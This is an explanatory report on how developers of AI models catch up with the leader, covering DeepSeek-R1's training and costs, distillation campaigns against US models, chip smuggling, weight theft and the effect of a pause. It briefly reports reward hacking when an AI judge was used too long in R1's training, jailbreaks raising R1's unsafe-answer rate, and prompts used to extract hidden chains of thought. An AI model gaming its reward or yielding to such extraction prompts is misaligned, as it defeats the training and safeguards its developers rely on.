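Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The algorithm also limits how much any one update can change the model.

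The usual alternative to GRPO trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantages were these savings and its ease of use.

After 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake," had become five to seven times as common. This ability built partly on the base model's earlier training on a large amount of mathematics and code. When DeepSeek tried the same training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The recipe therefore mainly helped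 developers that already had a strong base model.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples made by cleaning up correct R1-Zero answers. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. DeepSeek used an AI judge of helpfulness only in the final 400 steps of this round, because longer use led to reward hacking.

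These extra stages made R1 much more pleasant to use but barely improved its math. On an automated test of which answers people would prefer, the score rose from 25% to 88%. R1's AIME score was 79.8%, only about 2 points above R1-Zero's, so the simple loop had already produced most of what made o1 remarkable.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from other developers on R1's 800,000 examples. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME. A model of the same size scored 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Copying R1's reasoning therefore worked better for a small model than learning to reason by trial and error, and it took less compute.

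### How close was R1 to o1?

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 from December 17, 2024.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
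| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so differences of a point or two mean little. R1 was about level with o1 in contest mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can most easily check answers. It was clearly behind in factual knowledge, science and one of the two practical coding tests. It also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

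Old contest problems can also leak into training data, but the 2025 AIME took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems on that exam and o1 solved 80%, so R1's ability was real.

DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI depends on the model and test used to measure it. R1 came out about five weeks after the version of o1 in the table, but that understates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had already reported a 74% AIME score for o1 in September. Measured from that announcement, DeepSeek was about four months behind in contest mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, R1 still scored below o1-preview's 73.3%. R1 matched some of o1's results, but OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

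### What R1 cost

Much of the alarm about R1 came from the belief that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million to match what had cost American companies billions. That figure covered only the base model. DeepSeek did not publish R1's own training cost until September 2025, when Nature printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American explained in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

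Two other figures, both unconfirmed, cover DeepSeek as a whole. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips DeepSeek reportedly had would cost about $1 billion. Windows Central cited a separate report that DeepSeek had spent up to $1.6 billion.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for making training examples, $82,000 for R1 | The base model, earlier experiments, staff, buying the chips |
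| $5.58 million | Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3 | The reasoning stage, research, experiments, data, staff, buying the chips |
| About $1 billion | The reported 50,000 chips | Staff, power and other running costs |
| Up to $1.6 billion | Reported company spending, including $944 million in operating costs | Any division between R1 and DeepSeek's other work |

Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The $294,000 figure has similar gaps. Before the final runs, DeepSeek tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it tried reinforcement learning on several other models, some without success. It also reported failing with two more complicated approaches, one that graded each step of the reasoning and another that searched through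 a tree of possible answers, as game-playing programs do. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for a base model and for its own failed experiments.

But the small figure is the relevant one for a developer that already has a base model and the paper. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. The two runs took less than 12 days in total and used about 1% of the chips that DeepSeek reportedly had. If these numbers are right, very little of the four-month lag was computing time. Most of it must have gone into working out the method and preparing the base model, data and software, and publication saved the next follower much of that work.

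### Rediscovery and release

OpenAI and others have alleged that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs, which DeepSeek denies. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the base model's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether their method depended on such material, they applied it to a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024. That model came out a month before o1-preview, so it could not have learned to reason from o1's outputs. Its AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained conventionally, though this was still far below R1's score.

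Other companies also found working methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, from 2024, scored 50.0% on the AIME in DeepSeek's tests, compared with the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. When several developers reach similar results within months, the leader can't assume that stopping one leak would have preserved its advantage. But these developers had all seen o1, so the case shows how quickly others can rediscover a method once they know it works. It is little evidence of how long a secret might last if the leader never announced the result.

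By releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek also made this level of ability permanently available. Users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its developer service, but DeepSeek could not withdraw the copies of R1 on other people's computers. The paper made the method public too. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed it for Nature, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand," allowing others to check and improve its algorithms.

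This matters for safety because a follower can reproduce a leader's abilities without its precautions. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25% of a set of risky questions. When testers added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training, the figure rose to 86%, compared with 12% for o1. An external filter reduced R1's figure to 4%, but DeepSeek had no way to make people who downloaded the model use the filter. The comparison with o1 is somewhat unfair to R1, since OpenAI probably had its own filters around o1, though OpenAI could keep those filters in place.

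When a competitor matches a released model, the developer permanently loses its lead only at that model's level of capability. By January 2025, four months after o1-preview, OpenAI could no longer use a monopoly on o1-like reasoning to gain time for safety work, but it could still have a lead in something more advanced.

### "Less of a lead"

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on January 31, 2025, a user asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about R1. Altman called it a very good model and said that OpenAI would produce better ones but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025). He gave no figure in months. He has been right so far about the American lead over China, which has not returned to its 2024 peak. The lead did not keep shrinking from its January 2025 level, but his remark did not imply that it would.

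Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, was more worried about how developers would react. He warned that rivals who feel evenly matched will spend less on safety. In the first week of February, he told Clarke in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (2025) that effort was going into "who's going to win the race" rather than into avoiding a disaster. Bengio was about to present the first International AI Safety Report at a summit in Paris, where he added that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety," according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

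A short lead's effect on caution depends on what developers believe, so even an exaggerated claim of parity could make them less cautious. A leader that thinks a rival can match it for $6 million may decide that pausing is too risky, even if it is many months ahead. Bengio's warning was a prediction about behavior, so R1's test scores cannot confirm or refute it.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued in late January that people had misread the release. He was more impressed by the engineering of DeepSeek-V3, the base model from December 2024. Even so, he said V3 performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that it cost much less, though the gap was far smaller than people were claiming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

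He then compared V3 with the normal fall in costs. He estimated that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of ability by about four times a year, so a model matching a roughly year-old American one should have been three to four times cheaper. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by an amount equivalent to a further factor of two in cost. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost about eight times less than they had. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3's $5.58 million was only about five times less. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on the trend at best. It was new, however, for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

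Amodei said R1 essentially replicated o1, and that this had probably been very cheap for a company that already had V3. DeepSeek's published costs later supported his claim about the expense. He said developers were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for the moment, but he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions and then billions on reinforcement learning.

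His explanation also accounts for the difference between DeepSeek's two lags. The company was seven to ten months behind in base models, where progress already required a lot of money, and about four months behind in the new kind of training, where progress did not yet require as much. A follower may be able to catch up unusually fast just after a new method appears, so the gap at that point is a poor guide to how large the leader's advantage will be.

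Amodei argued that R1 made American export controls on chips more important. He expected companies to put any savings into better models rather than smaller budgets, so the developer with the most chips would still go furthest. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, so its success did not show that a company could compete without many chips. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

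Amodei's trend is less reassuring for a leader that wants to pause. If costs fall fourfold each year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's training budget can reach the leader's present level in about a year without spending more, and one with half the budget can do so in about six months. The leader can use the same savings to stay ahead only if it keeps working.

Later events partly support his prediction that R1's success would be hard to repeat. The American lead over China, measured in points on Epoch AI's index, grew again during 2025. But companies could still make good reasoning models as the method became more expensive, and by August 2026 several developers in both countries had models near the frontier.

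## How do followers catch up?

Followers usually have far less computing power than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was larger. Yet the best Chinese models have mostly stayed within months of the frontier. A follower can avoid much of the leader's expense because it knows which ideas worked and pays less for each step than the leader did. It can read about some of those ideas and hire people who understand others. It can also train on the output of the leader's products, get around controls on chips, or steal the leader's technology.

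### Knowing that it can be done

A leader spends much of its research money on ideas that fail. Once it announces a success, its rivals can drop the alternatives and put their people on an approach they know will work. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other runners broke soon afterwards.

The clearest measured case comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes very accurately, but described the design only in outline. Within about seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and the two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academics may have used only half as much compute as DeepMind.

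Reasoning models spread at least as fast after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch also reported a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Counting from the announcement understates the lag, because OpenAI must have had o1 working some time before. Rivals can't react to a result they haven't heard about, so the leader has some control over this route. But a company that needs customers and investors has strong reasons to announce its best work.

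### Published methods and people who move

DeepSeek's R1 paper gave any developer with a good base model a working recipe for training a reasoning model. Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.

Both kinds of knowledge also flow toward the leader. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs, and they can usually pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimated that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute. Open publication therefore helps a follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does.

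Copying also takes compute and time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't learn everything they need from other people's papers. And even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own version. If that took three months, the leader would have made three more months of progress by the time the follower finished.

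Economists have tried to measure such benefits in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch doubts that an effect of this kind could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### The falling cost of a given ability

A follower would catch up with any fixed level of ability even if it learned nothing directly from the leader, because that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Developers buy more and better chips and find methods that get more out of each one. Researchers call the product of computing power and the efficiency of these methods effective compute.

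Suppose the leader has *r* times the follower's compute, and effective compute grows by a factor *G* a year for both of them. After *t* years the follower's effective compute has grown by *G<sup>t</sup>*. It reaches the leader's present level when *G<sup>t</sup>* = *r*, which gives

lag in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *G*.

Suppose the leader has 3.5 times the follower's compute, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency triples every year. Then *G* is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, and the lag is 1.25 ÷ 2.01 = 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months. All three inputs are assumptions, so the table shows the lag in months for different values.

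| Leader's compute advantage | *G* = 4 | *G* = 7.5 | *G* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.5 times | 10.8 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 times | 19.9 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

At *G* = 7.5, each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds only about four months to its lead, whether the advantage grows from 2x to 4x or from 20x to 40x. Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" of two years would require a 56x advantage. The lead in months also shrinks when the whole field speeds up, even if the follower's share of the world's compute stays the same.

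The central estimate is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models, but this is partly luck. If the leader's real advantage is tenfold, the formula gives almost 14 months, which is the longest lag in Epoch's record. Several things could explain why the measured average is shorter. A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to how much goes into its best model, and the American advantage in training compute alone has grown, though not dramatically. Followers' models may also look better on public tests than they are, or followers may get more out of each chip, for instance by using the leader's models.

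The formula is least accurate just after a new method appears. Epoch guessed that o1 and R1 differed tenfold in compute, which would imply a lag of nearly 14 months. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's results in contest mathematics in about four months, during what Amodei called the crossover point.

The formula also leaves out secrecy, because it assumes that both developers get every efficiency improvement at the same time. If the follower learns each new method six months late, and efficiency triples every year, the leader's effective advantage rises from 3.5 to about 6, and the lag grows from 7.5 months to almost 11. Each month of secrecy therefore adds only a little over half a month to the lead, because hardware growth alone would close part of the gap.

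The value of *r* can also change. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between the United States and China had not changed much, which would explain why the lag in capabilities had not changed much either. But American companies were building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Epoch thought the compute gap might widen. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had said that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be growing. If the American advantage doubled from 3.5 to 7, the lag would rise to between 11 and 12 months. Companies with more chips can also run more AI researchers, so the same hardware advantage could matter more once AI systems do much of the research.

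### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has tried to keep *r* large by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), then Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control. Other inputs favor China or are roughly even. Chhabra credited China with far more science and engineering graduates and a large surplus of electricity.

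In May 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. With *G* at 7.5, the formula converts Nvidia's advantage of 25 to 1, growing to 50 to 1, into lags of 19 and 23 months. This comparison is rough because the totals cover whole industries and many companies share them. But the measured lag is much shorter, so Chinese developers must be getting computing power from elsewhere or compensating in other ways.

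Anthropic attributed the catching up to chip smuggling, rented computing power in foreign data centers, and distillation. Renting is the simplest way around an export rule. A Chinese company pays for time on Nvidia chips in another country and sends its programs over the internet, so no chip has to cross the Chinese border. Chinese developers also have chips they bought legally, either before the rules tightened or because the rules allowed them. Anthropic predicted a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closed these routes. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it would profit from such a lead.

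The amount of smuggled and rented compute is hard to establish because the buyers have every reason to hide it, but its value is easier to estimate. Under the central assumptions, a follower that doubles its compute by smuggling or renting cuts its lag by about four months. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research company SemiAnalysis, said that Moonshot AI was probably just as skilled as the American labs but had a big deficit in compute. Nathan Lambert reprinted the discussion in November (*Podcast #21*, on the same page as Lambert and Brand 2026).

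### How distillation works

Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, so a rival can collect only the text the models write. Most people now use "distillation" to mean training on that text.

A follower can use a stronger model in four ways, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explained:

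- It can have the model write new problems, tasks and answers to train on.
- It can collect the model's chains of thought. American companies mostly hide these, but users have found prompts that make models reveal or reconstruct them.
- It can have the model find errors, duplicates and low-quality material in existing training data.
- It can have the model grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, where no simple program can check the answer.

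Suppose a follower's model can hardly ever fix a complicated software bug. Reinforcement learning does not help much at first, because there are almost no successes to reward. The follower sends 50,000 bugs to the leader's model, keeps the fixes that pass the software's own tests, and trains its model to imitate them. If its model can then fix one bug in five, there are enough successes for reinforcement learning to reward. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appealed to companies short of compute because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

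Narrow skills with checkable answers transfer best. DeepSeek's small models, which it trained on R1's output, show how uneven the transfer can be.

| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics test, but less than half on graduate-level science and little more than a third on the AIME. Small distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts. Epoch AI estimated that reaching these students' scores without distillation from R1 would take several times as much compute on the science test and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, so the MATH result alone would greatly overstate the benefit of distillation.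 Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of abilities.

A saving of that size would close much of the gap between the predicted lag and the measured one. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the leader's effective advantage falls to about 3.3 times and the predicted lag falls from almost 14 months to about seven, which matches the measured average. This doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, since better engineering or a compute advantage of less than ten times would have the same effect.

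Distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead. The follower can copy only an existing model it can access, and then needs time to collect data and train. Meanwhile, the leader is working on its next model and can keep its best systems in-house. A distilled model can still beat a particular model it learned from. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert, who has built open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that a mid-sized Claude model was once better than the larger Claude models that had probably helped to train it. But to pass the newest frontier model, a follower must add something of its own, such as better reinforcement learning or a new method, and distillation can bring it close enough for that addition to be sufficient.

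### The campaigns reported in 2026

Many developers distill their own models, and distillation is not illegal. The dispute is over companies that copy competitors' models against the terms of use, often through false accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' output. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation about operators linked to Alibaba.

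| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning by agents |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |

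Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said that the companies had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' data-collection requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced chains of thought that Anthropic had not supplied. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a speed that makes it hard for a leader to keep a released model's skills to itself.

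*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, combined the two disclosures for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. Alibaba's share took place in just over six weeks, between April 22 and June 5. These numbers all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice and has long argued for tighter chip controls. SCSP described them as allegations that nobody had independently checked. They cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected against its own models.

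The US government went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

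The advisory is stronger evidence that the campaigns happened than that they were so important. The agencies inferred the importance from the campaigns' size and sophistication, and did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been otherwise. They also list the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain the inclusion of GPT-5, released in August 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

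Chinese sources confirm that distilling US models is common, but not that it is decisive. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne in November, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Later papers describe Alibaba using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages, and the delivery company Meituan using GPT-4o to plan how groups of AI agents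 should divide programming work.

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where a company had stolen intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Reuters found government documents in which Chinese authorities encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to copy American models.

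### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Both sides have an obvious stake, because narrowing the gap by copying would mean that chip controls are working and China's progress is partly borrowed, while narrowing it through Chinese engineering would make the controls look weaker.

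Lambert estimated that Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, most of it through MiniMax. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, since DeepSeek had used more than five times as many examples to fine-tune R1.

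CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, argued that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to so much trouble to distill American models if it didn't help them. It also noted that China has few equivalents of the American firms that pay experts to write training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data from American models instead. These arguments show that distillation is useful but not how useful, since a company would do it even to save 10% of its costs. CNAS acknowledged that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

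The most direct reply is *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other companies' models. The essay argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A rival's output can provide a starting point, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason without one. The hard parts are building varied tasks and graders that a model cannot trick, and a company has to do that work itself. The essay also compares distillation with the American practice of paying human experts for worked solutions. It argues that China has plenty of such experts and that its companies copy models mainly because copying is cheaper.

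Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicted that a complete cutoff from distillation would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot AI most and large technology companies with their own data much less. On this view, the leading Chinese developers use distillation but do not depend on it.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, takes a position between these and Washington's. He wrote that distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. After that first step, a developer still has much filtering and reinforcement learning to do. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and training on a poorly matched one can make the student worse. He concluded that distillation was becoming less important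 as reinforcement learning took up more of the training. Lambert wants open-weight models to succeed and has used distillation to build them, so he has an interest too.

Lambert and the US agencies disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot AI had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect, because the two models were released too close together, about five weeks apart. Both could be nearly right if Moonshot used the data in the last stage of training, where it could have changed some of K3's skills but could not have produced a model of that size and quality.

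Changes in the wider gap over time don't settle the question either. In SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead was about 26 points in September 2023. Most of the narrowing up to R1's release therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap grew again in 2025 while several of them were under way. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap halved in the summer of 2026, soon after Alibaba's campaign. SCSP cautioned that such data cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying.

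In September 2026, Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, discussed whether distillation explains the gap (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Lambert's main conclusion from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading. An April essay from Epoch AI, on which Denain had given comments, described distillation as the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up, but expressed doubt that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

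Even a moderate effect from distillation would matter to a leader that wants to pause. If distillation only doubles what a follower gets from its compute, the follower gains about four months under the central assumptions, more than half the average American lead.

### Stolen weights and secrets

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, gives the thief everything the model can do, while distillation copies only some of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. The thief can run the model without the owner's filters, remove its safety training, and use it as a teacher for distillation with access to every output probability.

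The standard study of this risk is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, breaking into buildings and exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last, from amateurs at the first level to top-priority operations by the most capable states at the fifth. A company that can keep out ordinary criminals may still have no defense against a foreign intelligence service. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access, but they thought protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

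Research secrets are easier to carry than weights and can stay useful for longer. A method that halves the cost of training helps with every later model, and a departing employee may be able to take it without copying any files. In the formula, stealing methods removes the extra lag that secrecy created.

The benefit of stealing a model, by contrast, fades as the model ages. Suppose a follower that is normally seven and a half months behind steals the leader's newest model and learns nothing from it. Its lag falls to zero that day, then grows by a month every month as the leader advances. After seven and a half months, the follower's own work reaches the level of the stolen model, and the lag is back to its normal length. A follower that studies the model or trains on it will keep some of the gain. Either way, the leader loses its lead at the moment of the theft, which may be when it was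 planning to use it.

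## What happens to the lead if the leader slows down?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but throughout that period American companies were working at full speed and selling access to their newest models. A leader planning a pause needs to know how fast Chinese developers would progress if the best American models stopped improving. Nobody has measured that, and it can't be inferred from the current lag.

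In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) proposed asking instead what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down together, without a deal with China.

### Homegrown and derived progress

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The derived part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, training environments that Chinese companies buy, espionage, returning researchers, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their own work.

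Suppose that when the leader pauses, the follower continues to make only the progress that doesn't derive from the leader, and let *h* be that share of the follower's normal progress. A pause of *P* months then shrinks a lead of *L* months to *L* − *hP*. A leader that is seven months ahead and pauses for six months keeps a one-month lead if the follower is fully independent, or a four-month lead if half of the follower's progress derives from the leader.

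| Homegrown share | Lead left after a six-month pause | Longest pause before the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 month | 7 months |
| 75% | 2.5 months | about 9 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 14 months |
| 25% | 5.5 months | 28 months |

Learning that the share is 50% instead of 100% would help a planner as much as doubling the lead to 14 months.

The share is little more than a guess. The newsletter essay *America First* notes that it is hard to separate the talent of Chinese teams from the other causes of their success. It reprints a rough breakdown by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, and adds that Leech may not be very confident in it. The essay argues that if the breakdown is about right, slowing American companies would probably also slow the development of open-weight models elsewhere.

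The lag formula suggests a share near one half. It predicts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the kind of handicap Epoch AI described, would lag by about twice the measured average. If American help explains the whole difference, a follower working alone would need about 14 months to reach the leader's present level, as in the 50% row. If better engineering in China explains it, the follower would need only seven months.

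### What continues during a pause

The simple calculation is too kind to the leader, because derived progress would not stop on the first day of a pause.

| Source of derived progress | What happens when the leader pauses |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues until the follower has learned what it can from models already on sale |
| Smuggled chips | Keep working, and smugglers can bring in more |
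| American models used as research assistants | Keep helping, but stop improving |
| Stolen or leaked methods | Existing secrets can still get out, but the leader produces fewer new ones |

A follower seven months behind still has plenty to copy when the leader pauses. If it kept its normal pace for the first two months and then slowed to half, a six-month pause would leave the leader three months ahead instead of four. Progress from smuggled chips counts as homegrown here, since it would continue during a pause unless the United States stopped the smuggling. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is comparatively easy to fix.

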